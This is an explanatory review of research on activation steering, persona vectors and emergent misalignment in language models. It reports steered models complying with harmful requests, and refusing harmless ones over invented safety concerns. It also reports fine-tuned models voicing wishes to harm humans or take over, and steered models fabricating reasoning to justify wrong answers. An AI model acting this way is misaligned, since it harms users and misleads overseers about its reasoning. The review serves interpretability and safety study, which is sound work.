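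Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a direction in Qwen2.5-14B that roughly corresponds to a general tendency to approve or disapprove. They extracted it from the model's opinions on 175 value statements, such as whether abortion should be legal. Steering along it also changed whether the model classed news headlines as positive or negative, and whether it accepted simple facts about alphabetical order. It had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". So when steering changes unrelated decisions, it may have shifted only this tendency and not the model's character.

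### One preference direction and six personas

The expression reading also suggests that a vector's effect should depend on the persona already in place. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and had it choose which to do. From its choices among 6,000 tasks, they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more the model prefers it. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation at the end of the prompt, and called the probe's weights the preference vector. The model had no persona prompt at this stage, so the vector comes from the Assistant's choices alone. The probe's predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities.

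To steer a choice between two tasks, researchers added the vector at the tokens describing one task and subtracted it at the tokens describing the other. They set the strength as a fraction of the activations' average length. As the strength increased from −0.06 to 0.06, the probability that the Assistant chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction had no effect.

Gilg and colleagues then used prompts to create six other personas: a cruel character called Damien Kross, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and an AI called Aura that claims to have experiences. The same vector raised the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average, with increases between 0.81 and 0.96 for every persona. Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect.

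The Assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.24, which is surprising because those utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's own. The researchers also used the probe to score replies to harmful requests and to harmless versions of them. Under the Assistant, the harmless replies scored 4.52 points higher, while under the evil persona the harmful ones scored 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on a separate model's representation of the text did not show this reversal. So in Gemma, the vector seems to represent how much the current persona likes something rather than a fixed list of the Assistant's favourite tasks. The evidence from a second model, Qwen-3.5-122B, is weaker because the gap between harmful and harmless replies narrowed but did not reverse.

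### Does the vector make a persona more like itself?

On open-ended prompts, the preference vector appeared to make the evil persona more evil and the contrarian more contrarian. On questions that asked the model to reflect on itself, a judge's average rating of how evil the evil persona was rose from 3.14 without steering to 4.9 at a strength of 0.03. The Assistant's rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, at every strength. We would expect this if steering strengthened whichever persona was already present.

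But persona switching could explain the evil ratings too. When Gilg and colleagues gave the model the evil prompt and asked what makes a meaningful life, it refused to play the part and praised connection and growth. With steering, it talked about betrayal and well-timed misfortune. They describe the steering vector as suppressing a "refusal character" so that the evil voice comes through. If replies are scored from 1 to 5 and each is either a refusal (1) or fully evil (5), an average of 3.14 means that just over half are evil, and an average of 4.9 means that nearly all are. The scores of individual replies would show whether the evil persona became more intense or appeared more often.

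Steering also changed the Assistant's choices without making it sound evil, whereas the expression reading predicts a new manner with the same choices. At a strength of 0.05, the Assistant complied with 65% of harmful requests, compared with none before steering, and turned down some ordinary work as beneath it. At −0.05, it refused harmless requests because of invented safety concerns.

Gilg and colleagues consider a rival interpretation, that the vector makes the model comply more closely with its persona prompt. An evil prompt would then produce a more evil model, and the Assistant, which has no such prompt, would not become evil. They offer six arguments against this:

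- **Choices that contradict the prompt.** The vector could make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one. If it increased compliance with the prompt, it should favour the harmful task regardless of which one the researchers steered.
- **Moving the prompt.** They placed the evil prompt in an earlier message instead of next to the tasks. Steering still moved the probability of the chosen task from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 before.
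- **Characters without prompts.** In a small Llama model, a probe trained on the ordinary Assistant predicted the preferences of characters that other researchers had created by further training.
- **Conflicting instructions.** When a prompt said that the model loved maths but hated cheese, the probe tracked how the model's liking for a maths problem about cheese changed. The prompt doesn't say which feeling should win.
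- **The source of the vector.** The researchers trained the original probe without a persona prompt. They acknowledge that this is a reason to doubt the rival interpretation, not experimental evidence against it.
- **Effects on the Assistant.** Steering strongly changed the Assistant, even though it had no persona prompt, and at both extremes it did less of what the user asked.

The evil persona's choice of harmless tasks is the strongest of these, because simple compliance is unlikely to explain why steering controls the model's choices. This result is less relevant to the open-ended replies, where the vector might still help the model stay in a role. Gilg and colleagues say they have not ruled out every explanation based on instructions, or on a task becoming more noticeable to the model.

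Steering controlled the personas' choices almost completely, but it may not have changed their values. The researchers added the vector to the description of a task, which may have made that task look better by the persona's existing standards. To find out whether the values changed, we would need to steer one choice and see whether later, unsteered choices between other tasks also change.

Gilg and colleagues' results do not support a stronger version of the expression reading, in which even the evil persona is a mask worn by one underlying character, the Assistant. If this version were right, probes trained on other personas should make errors that lean towards the Assistant's preferences. The errors leaned more towards the preferences of the persona used to train the probe. Once the researchers allowed for this, the errors did not lean especially towards the Assistant's preferences, and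 resembled the mathematician's slightly more.

There are other reasons for caution. In Qwen, the preference vector predicted choices very well but barely affected them, changing the probability by 0.06 in a test with only ten pairs of tasks. Probes also failed to transfer between Qwen's Assistant and a sadistic character created by fine-tuning. Removing the preference vector from Gemma's activations left 98 to 99% of its choices unchanged, so a vector that can control a persona's choices may not be what the persona normally uses to make them.

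The preference vector also represents preference rather than a trait such as malice. Persona vectors for evil can make the ordinary Assistant sound malicious, which the preference vector did not do. Trait directions may therefore work differently, even if the preference vector only amplifies existing personas.

### Steered answers and the model's own reasoning

If steering changes only what a character shows, the model's reasoning might stay honest while its answers change. Lu and colleagues tested this by having the model write out its reasoning before answering. When they steered it towards a wrong answer, it often invented a reason to match. For example, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" to support the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order. On factual questions, it sometimes reasoned correctly and then gave an answer that contradicted its reasoning.

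The researchers also asked for longer arguments about controversial statements. Each unit of steering moved the opinion in the final answer by 0.785 and the opinion in the reasoning by 0.467. If the two scales are comparable, the reasoning moved about 60% as far as the answer. This partly fits the view that steering changes only how strongly the character shows, but steering clearly affected the reasoning too.

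In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered five models on yes-or-no questions about history, logic, social behaviour and sport. When steering led to a wrong answer, they sorted the model's reasoning by whether its premises were true and whether the answer followed from them.

| | Answer follows from the premises | Answer does not follow |
|---|---|---|
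| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Correct reasoning, then an unsupported answer |
| At least one false premise | Invented support for the answer | Incoherent reasoning |

Steered models sometimes invented support for their answers and sometimes gave answers without support. In one case, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, in response to a question it answered correctly without steering. Incoherent reasoning became more common as steering got stronger.

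Frank reasoning before a steered answer is weak evidence that the model still has a frank character underneath. If steering changed only what the model said at the end and left its knowledge the same, we might expect correct reasoning followed by an unsupported answer. But a model's reasoning is an unreliable guide to how it reaches its answers, even without steering. Cox and colleagues could usually predict the final answer from activations recorded before the reasoning began.

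Reasoning can also work against a change in character. When Zeng and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b towards malice in their 53-trait audit, its reasoning still contained some refusals. The steering had evidently not replaced everything about the Assistant, though what remained could be a trained habit of checking for harmful content rather than a whole character with its own values.

Models can also recover without a separate stage of reasoning. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic. While the steering was still active, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself 3.8% of the time with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. Switching off 26 internal features reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, so particular parts of the model seem to contribute to the recovery. But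 the steering did not push the model towards a trait. The model may have recovered because it kept its representation of the user's question, which it would need whether its character was frank or flattering.

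## Does moving one trait move the others with it?

If steering makes a different persona more likely, the model should take on all of that persona's traits together. For example, if steering towards sycophancy makes the persona of a warm, dishonest flatterer more likely, the model should also become warmer and less honest. But if each trait can be adjusted independently, the same steering could leave warmth and honesty unchanged. Researchers can therefore test for personas by steering one trait and measuring the others.

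Even if steering one trait moves others, the traits could still be continuous, because continuous traits can be correlated. Height and weight both vary by degrees, for example, but taller people tend to be heavier. A model trained on human text could likewise learn that warm people are often agreeable, and connect the two traits without having a fixed warm and agreeable character.

### Which pattern would count as a package?

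In an earlier example, one persona was 80 points higher than the other for sycophancy and 40 points higher for warmth. If steering changes only how often each persona replies, average warmth must always change by half as much as average sycophancy, whichever vector is used, even one extracted for warmth. Correlated dials don't have to keep a fixed ratio, as these invented figures show.

| Vector added | Change with two personas | Change with correlated dials |
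|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Sycophancy +40, warmth +20 | Sycophancy +40, warmth +15 |
| Warmth | Sycophancy +20, warmth +10 | Sycophancy +15, warmth +40 |

A constant ratio would not prove that there are two personas, because a single continuous variable that controlled both traits would also keep the ratio constant. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to compare individual replies at the same steering strength and see whether the most sycophantic ones are also the warmest by a wide margin. But if the ratio changes from one vector to another, the model can't be switching between the same two personas, and an explanation based on switching would require at least three.

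### Five agentic traits and one axis

In Yap's study of a mixture-of-experts model, steering one trait appears to have moved the others with it. Yap measured how each of five steering vectors affected all five traits, and concluded that the vectors mainly moved the model along one "agency axis", from deferring to the user to acting alone. Every vector changed at least one other trait as much as, or more than, the trait it was meant to change. The table gives the effects at a steering strength of 2, as Cohen's d.

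| Vector | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool-use eagerness | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |

The table omits the effects on deference because they are the autonomy effects with the sign reversed. Yap counted a scenario as autonomous if the model never asked the user for help and as deferential if it did. Yap acknowledges that one measure determines the other, and bases the claim of a single axis on tool use and risk-taking, which Yap counted separately.

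Those counts suggest at least two patterns. The vectors for autonomy, tool-use eagerness and deference raised tool use about as much as autonomy. The persistence and risk-calibration vectors raised autonomy far more than tool use and made the model stop after fewer turns. The very large autonomy effects may largely reflect inactivity, because a model that makes no tool calls never asks for help and so counts as autonomous. The way Cohen's d scales each effect could explain some of the differences in ratio, but not why only two of the vectors lowered persistence. These results therefore don't fit well with the idea that the model switches between one deferential persona and one independent persona.

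The model also acted differently under different vectors. Without steering, none of its tool calls executed code. Code execution made up 48% of its calls under the autonomy vector but 5% under the tool-use vector at a strength of 3, where it mostly searched the web. An independent persona with settled habits would presumably have acted much the same whichever vector brought it out.

Yap found that the five vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, even though their effects overlapped. The highest cosine similarity for any pair was 0.086, where 0 is a right angle. Most of the vectors belong to different layers, which makes these comparisons hard to interpret, but the tool-use and risk-calibration vectors share a layer and had a similarity of −0.065.

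Steering vectors at right angles can have the same effect. Suppose that later layers add the first two entries of the activation, and the sum determines whether the model acts. Steering by (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises this sum by 1, although the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0. Cosine similarity therefore compares the vectors' directions, not their effects on the model's behavior. Yap interprets the results as different vectors leading to the same "behavioral attractor", but a shared calculation like this one would also explain them, without any tendency for the model to settle into a particular state.

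### The Big Five move together

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether removing the overlap between vectors also removes their side effects. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B towards and away from each of the Big Five traits. A judge model scored the interview answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. They then adjusted the vectors so that every pair was at right angles and repeated the test.

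The simplest adjustment of this kind subtracts from one vector its projection on another. For a vector v and a unit vector u, the result is

v′ = v − (v·u)u

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and u is (1, 0), then v·u is 0.6, and subtracting (v·u)u from v leaves v′ = (0, 0.8), which is at right angles to u. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) applies this subtraction to two behaviours that developers would like to separate: giving in to a user without good reason, and changing an answer when the evidence supports it. Bhandari and colleagues also used a method that adjusts all five vectors at once, so the result doesn't depend on which comes first.

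The table shows their results for Llama. Each figure is the score with positive steering minus the score with negative steering, so the largest possible value is 4.

| Steered trait | Effect on that trait | Largest side effect | Effect after adjustment | Largest side effect after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | Neuroticism −3.5 | 2.9 | Neuroticism −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | Neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9 | Agreeableness +2.6 |
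| Extraversion | 3.0 | Neuroticism −3.1 | 3.0 | Neuroticism −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | Conscientiousness +2.8 | 3.7 | Neuroticism −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | Agreeableness −3.1 | 3.2 | Agreeableness −3.1 |

The side effects were about as large as the intended effects, and they remained large after the adjustment. Fluency also fell, for example from 4.9 to as low as 3.8 when the researchers steered towards extraversion with adjusted vectors. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the overlapping parts of the vectors help the model write well, and that the traits remain linked even when their vectors are independent.

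Steering towards openness also raised agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion and lowered neuroticism, which Bhandari and colleagues describe as movement along a broader social axis. The traits may be linked in the model, or steering may have made its answers more pleasant in general. A judge who reads a cheerful, cooperative answer may rate it as more open, more agreeable and calmer without clear evidence of each. Yap cites research that found something similar in human questionnaires, where a "general factor of personality" partly accounts for all five traits.

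One set of results is evidence against the idea that steering switches the model between two personas. After a milder adjustment of the vectors, steering Llama towards openness raised conscientiousness by 1.90 and extraversion by 2.90. Steering it towards conscientiousness raised conscientiousness by 3.11 but lowered extraversion by 1.22. If there were only two personas, the more conscientious one would be either more or less extraverted than the other, so extraversion should have moved in the same direction both times. More than two personas could explain these results, and so could continuous traits that are correlated with each other.

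### Are these the combinations found in people?

If models learn their personas from human text, we might expect their traits to correlate as they do in people. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested this with prompts instead of steering. They asked three models to adopt high, low or unspecified levels of six personality traits, then gave them a questionnaire. They compared the correlations between traits in the models' answers with those in answers from people in five countries or regions.

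The patterns in different human populations correlated with one another at 0.558 on average. The correlation with the human pattern was 0.432 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.056 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted whether two traits would rise together or move in opposite directions 69.1% of the time, close to the 71.9% for the human comparison. The models therefore differ a lot in how closely their combinations of traits resemble those of humans, even though they all followed instructions to raise or lower a single trait.

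The side effects also depended on the direction of the change. Feng and colleagues measured how much other traits changed per point of change in the requested trait, and compared this with the relationship between those traits in people. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error was 0.34 when they requested a low level of the trait and 0.69 when they requested a high one. These results don't fit well with a package of just two personas, because moving towards either one should change the traits in the same ratio. The difference would be easier to explain if the model used one sort of character for low levels and another for high levels, or if traits already near the top of the scale had less room to rise.

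### Can better vectors separate the traits?

Other researchers have had more success in combining traits. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kang and colleagues in which vectors combined well by simple addition if they were nearly at right angles. Those vectors were for attributes other than the Big Five, so this finding may not conflict with the Big Five results. Right angles may prevent interference only when later layers use the two directions separately rather than combining them.

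*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a way to produce a chosen profile of several traits with little interference between them. The researchers fitted each new vector on activations that already included the shifts from earlier vectors, so that it would work when the vectors were applied together. Without this step, the success rate for combinations of traits fell significantly.

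This is some of the better evidence against the view that a model has only a few fixed personas. If a model could only switch between a few complete characters, fitting the vectors differently might change which one appeared, but it couldn't produce combinations of traits that none of them had. The side effects of ordinary steering may therefore come partly from the vectors rather than from a fixed connection between the traits.

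The order of steering can matter too. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers steered a model for both power and coordination. With one method, when they steered power second, they could control it precisely, and changes in coordination had almost no effect on it. When they steered power first, it was harder to control, and steering coordination strongly affected it. A fixed link between the two traits would not by itself explain this difference.

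*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compares trait vectors with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors didn't change Llama-3.1-8B's choices or impair its reasoning, so when one trait's vector affects choices related to another trait, the effect probably comes from something the traits share rather than from the size of the push. Many of the overlaps in the study are easy to understand. For example, directions for risk-taking in five areas of life had cosine similarities between 0.44 and 0.87.

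### Steering two traits to the maximum

Zeng and colleagues' audit included all 171 pairs of its 19 generic traits in Qwen3-8B. Zeng and colleagues added both vectors at layer 20, each at the maximum strength of 2.5, and compared each trait's score with the highest score it reached when steered alone. They sorted the pairs as follows:

- A pair is **constructive** if both traits score at least 50 and neither falls by more than 20 points.
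- It is **dominant** if one trait scores at least 50 and the other falls by more than 20 points.
- It is **destructive** if both traits fall by more than 20 points.

These definitions overlap, so the exact counts depend on which label takes priority. For example, if one trait falls from 90 to 60 and the other from 80 to 30, the pair is both dominant and destructive. In the table below, a natural trait is one the model already shows strongly without steering.

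| Kind of pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.5 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.9 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.0 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 | |

Every destructive pair consisted of two steerable traits, such as evil with sarcasm, anger with evil, or evil with sycophancy. In pairs of one natural and one steerable trait, the natural trait usually stayed high, and if either trait fell, it was the steerable one. Zeng and colleagues describe natural traits as anchors. But some natural traits may simply survive damage better, since a confused reply can still be long enough to count as loquacious.

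Suppose steering for two traits made the model switch between two personas, each scoring 90 for one trait and 0 for the other. If each persona gave half the replies, both traits would average 45, and no other split could bring both to 50. Both do reach 50 in the constructive pairs, so either some replies showed both traits or each persona had some of the other's trait. Many traits can evidently appear together in Qwen, as we would expect if traits worked like dials, though a single persona with both traits would give the same result.

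The destructive pairs are harder to interpret. Anger and evil both suit a villain, so if their vectors made a villainous persona more likely, adding the two should have strengthened both traits. Instead, the traits weakened each other. The vectors in destructive pairs were also the most alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones.

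The size of the push may explain why. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of c, their sum is √(2 + 2c) times as long as either one. For the average similarities in the audit, this factor is between 1.40 and 1.57, so the combined push was about 50% larger than the strongest push in the single-trait tests. That could easily take the model past the point where its replies become incoherent.

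Competition between two specialists would also produce destructive pairs, since each score could fall from 90 to 45. Those scores would sum to 90, but the average sum for destructive pairs was 56. This suggests that the model lost both traits rather than switching between them, unless the traits had scored only about 56 when steered alone. Researchers could repeat the test with each vector at half strength. If anger and evil then rose together, the original collapse would have come from steering too strongly.

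### A direction for two traits at once

Zai and colleagues extracted a new vector for the combination they wanted instead of adding two vectors. They used eight psychological functions based on Carl Jung's theory, such as introverted thinking, which emphasises logical consistency, and extraverted intuition, which explores possibilities. They treat these as convenient labels, since the theory is controversial in psychology.

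The researchers had models play more than 2,100 fictional characters, including Jay Gatsby and Sancho Panza, and scored each character with a questionnaire. The direction for a single function was the difference of means between the ten characters with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest. For a joint direction, they ranked the characters by the sum of two scores and did the same. They then found the weighted sum of the two single directions that came closest to the joint one:

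u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + r

Here u₁ and u₂ are the single directions, u₁₂ is the unit-length joint direction, and r is the part of u₁₂ that no combination of u₁ and u₂ can reproduce. If the traits could be adjusted independently and their directions were measured perfectly, r should be close to 0.

| Average length of r | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two matching functions | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
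| Two unrelated functions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Random vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A residual of 0.38 means that the two single directions account for about 86% of the joint direction's squared length, since 1 − 0.38² is 0.86. In Llama, even the directions for unrelated functions account for about 41% of that squared length, so all the directions seem to share something. The residuals varied between combinations. They were 0.24 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma for introverted intuition with extraverted thinking, but 0.65 and 0.68 for introverted sensing with extraverted intuition.

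The residual could mean that some combinations form a distinct character, with features that neither trait has alone. But it could also come from the choice of characters, because each group contained only ten, and the ten with the highest combined score may differ from the others in ways unrelated to either function. Zai and colleagues could estimate this effect by extracting the same direction twice from different characters and measuring the residual between the two versions. They did not test whether the weighted sum of single directions changes behaviour in the same way as the joint direction, which matters more for steering than how closely the vectors match.

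### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

The best-known case of traits changing together is emergent misalignment, which comes from training on narrow harmful data such as insecure code or bad medical advice. A model trained to write insecure code may output statements that it wants to harm humans or take over the world. A change in code quality alone seems unlikely to have this effect.

According to the persona selection model, training on insecure code makes malicious personas more likely, because malicious people write such code more often than conscientious people do. Marks and colleagues support this with inoculation prompting, a variation in which the user's requests in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code. Training on the same code then no longer makes the language model broadly misaligned. The persona selection model predicts this result, because writing insecure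 code on request is weak evidence about a person's character.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies a feature that may be part of the mechanism. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after the harmful training. Steering the original model with feature 10 made it misaligned more effectively than steering with any other feature they tested. In the pretraining data, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among prompts designed to overcome safety training, it was most active on those that tried to give the assistant a different character. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature because it seemed to represent a character with consistent traits rather than one trait.

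*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to four open models. Harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and personas used to bypass safety training, and weakened those for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature could make as many as 62% of an ordinary model's replies misaligned, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

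A feature that controls several traits together is good evidence that those traits are linked. It doesn't show that they must be either fully present or absent, because steering can strengthen the feature by a little or a lot. A model could have a range of characters between the Assistant and the villain, with deception, sarcasm and malice all increasing from one to the other.

### Is emergent misalignment a single direction?

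If harmful training always brings out the same persona, different kinds of harmful data should change a model in the same way. Early work by Soligo and colleagues supported this, finding that the misalignment directions of models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity depends on the format of the data.

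In Olmo-3.1-32B, directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, while directions from medical advice and insecure code were nearly at right angles, with a similarity of −0.04. Format also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, for example, the resulting direction in Qwen2.5-32B had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original.

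Two directions at right angles can have the same effect, so Li and colleagues also tested what happens when each is removed from a model's activations. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned but coherent replies 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are clearly not interchangeable, which counts against one universal malicious persona with a single direction. There could still be several malicious personas, each with its own direction.

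Other experiments suggest that even within one model, a single direction may not capture the whole change. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) restricted a steering vector to a small number of dimensions, then gradually allowed more. The share of misaligned replies from Qwen3.5-27B grew with each increase, although a few dimensions produced most of the effect. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) describes small artificial tasks in which one direction could make a model misaligned but only partly reverse the effect of misalignment training. The paper suggests that training moves the model into a basin that is hard to leave. That would fit a stable persona, but training may also have changed parts of the model that the direction doesn't affect.

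Li and colleagues go further and argue that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. Before the harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the model's activations. After training, prompts closer to the training data produced more evil replies, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They argue that a model that had become evil in general should be evil regardless of distance.

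The original models were also given a system prompt telling them to act evil. On a broader set of prompts, the average correlation was then −0.08, compared with −0.75 after harmful training. But the correlation with the evil prompt varied widely between models. It was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, where harmful training had produced −0.65. The contrast between training and prompting is therefore not consistent across models.

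Persona switching could also explain why evilness falls as prompts become less similar to the training data. A malicious persona might stay just as evil but answer those prompts less often. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances from the data, with one reply to each, so a falling average doesn't show whether the replies became milder or fewer of them were evil.

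They also found that meaningless changes to a prompt could have a large effect. They made 200 versions of each of eight questions by adding random tokens to the end, then collected 30 replies to each version. The average evilness score for a question typically varied by 52 to 74 points between versions, depending on the model. Some of this variation must be chance, because each average came from only 30 replies. Still, a character that random tokens can alter this much is not very stable, whether it changes gradually or abruptly.

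### Does the change come suddenly in training?

These comparisons between finished models can't show whether misalignment developed gradually or all at once, and its timing during training remains unclear. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows that this timing is easy to misread. The researchers made models misaligned and then trained them on good examples, a few of which seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately. But the sudden recovery was largely due to differences in response length between the two datasets. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

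Even reliably measuring when the change happens would not settle whether the model has fixed personas. A steady rise in the log-odds of a malicious persona can look gradual or sudden depending on how often researchers test the model, as with steering strength. A single character that became more malicious could also produce the same curve. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to save the model partway through the change and compare individual replies across several traits.

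## Do many different characters form a continuum in the activations?

Research on emergent misalignment mostly compares the Assistant with one malicious character. Researchers can test whether characters in general form a continuum by having a model play hundreds of them and recording its activations for each. If they do, almost any two characters should have others between them in the activations, whereas if the model has a few separate personas, the activations should form clusters with little between them.

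### Recording hundreds of roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues recorded three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) playing different roles. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including a gamer, a consultant, a ghost and a hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under each prompt they asked the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 replies per role, and they collected another 1,200 from the ordinary Assistant.

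A judge model then labelled the replies. In "fully role-playing" replies, the model never mentioned being an AI. In "somewhat role-playing" replies, it still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. The researchers discarded replies in which it did not take on the role at all. If at least ten replies had the same role and label, the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of those replies and called the result a role vector. One role could produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".

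Gemma produced 448 role vectors, Qwen 463 and Llama 377. Since there were only 275 roles, at least 173 must have had both a full and a partial vector in Gemma, 188 in Qwen and 102 in Llama. So these models often take on a role only partly, instead of either remaining the Assistant or becoming someone else. However, the full and partial replies may have come from different questions.

### Principal component analysis

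A role vector has thousands of entries, too many to plot. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis (PCA), as Zou and colleagues did to find an honesty direction, but kept several directions instead of one. The first component is the direction along which the vectors vary most, measured by the sum of their squared distances from the average along that direction. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

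In a toy example, four roles have activations with two entries that already average to zero:

| Role | Activation | Position on first component | Position on second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0 |
| Ghost | (−3, −3) | −4.24 | 0 |
| Teenager | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| Hive | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1.41 |

The squared positions add up to 36 on the first component and 4 on the second, so the first accounts for 90% of the variance. Each of the activation's two entries accounts for only half.

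In the real data, 4 components accounted for 70% of the variance between role vectors in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component was much the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The roles' similarities to this component had a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models.

The other components differed more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective beings, such as swarms and hives, to individuals, such as teenagers. In Gemma, it ran from informal roles, such as chefs and bartenders, to systematic ones, such as theorists. Gemma's third component had almost nothing in common with the third components of Qwen and Llama.

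The ordinary Assistant was near one end of the first component, only 3% of the full range from the most extreme role. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 27% of the range from either end. The researchers therefore defined a direction called the Assistant Axis, the average activation of the ordinary Assistant minus the average of the fully role-playing vectors. Like most trait directions, it is a difference of means. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity to the first component was above 0.71 in every model.

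This structure seems to come largely from pretraining. When Gemma's base model processed the same replies, its first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. The base model evidently represents the same differences between characters, but it was reading the chat model's text, so it might not play the characters in the same way when writing its own.

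### What the components can't show

Hundreds of roles lie along an axis that runs from consultant to ghost, which looks like a continuum. The Assistant also has close neighbours, such as the generalist and the interpreter, so it doesn't seem to be separate from every other character. But some of these neighbours may just be the Assistant playing a role, because without steering, the models typically still called themselves AIs when they played roles near the Assistant's end of the axis.

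The small number of components isn't evidence for a continuum either. Any five points fit in four dimensions, so a model with five fixed characters would need at most four components. Costa and Vicente used a related measure, the participation ratio, on 1,000 personas in Qwen3. It estimates how many directions the variation is spread across, by squaring the total variance and dividing by the sum of the squared variances along each component. In the toy example, this gives 40²/(36² + 4²), or about 1.2. The ratio would be the same whether the roles were evenly spread or clustered, as long as the variances were the same.

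Role vectors can also hide gaps because they are averages. Suppose a model playing a poet gives half its replies as a teacher of poetry, at position 8 on some axis, and half as a bohemian, at position 2. The poet's role vector is then at 5, where there are no replies. The researchers reduced this problem by separating full from partial role-play before averaging, but two different ways of fully playing a poet would still be averaged into one vector.

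The choice of characters matters too. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) applied PCA to a different set of personas in two smaller models. The first component ran from refusal to frustration, the second separated Chinese from Indian culture, and the third separated emoji from capital letters. The Assistant Axis might therefore be the main difference among Lu's 275 roles, but not among all the characters a model can play. Somewhat reassuringly, Lu and her colleagues found a similar first component when they repeated the analysis with 240 traits. It ran from calm and methodical to flippant and bitter.

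### From language model to named human

Steering along the Assistant Axis produced changes that look more like switches between kinds of character. Christina Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the Assistant's end of the axis, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked the models questions such as "Who are you?" while steering them away from the Assistant.

When Qwen played a debugger without steering, it gave its name as Qwen and said it was a language model. With steering, it became Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and spoke of praying to "the god of the code". The models differed in which identities they tended to adopt:

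| Model | Steered away from the Assistant | Steered further |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human and nonhuman identities about equally often | Theatrical, mystical voice |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mostly nonhuman identities | Theatrical, mystical voice |
| Qwen 3 32B | Mostly human identities, often with invented life stories | Mystical voice |

Persona switching could explain why steering along the Assistant Axis led to different characters in different models. Steering may make the Assistant less likely and other personas more likely, and each model could have its own set of alternatives. The axis also points towards the average of many roles, not towards any particular one, so it isn't surprising that the characters differed.

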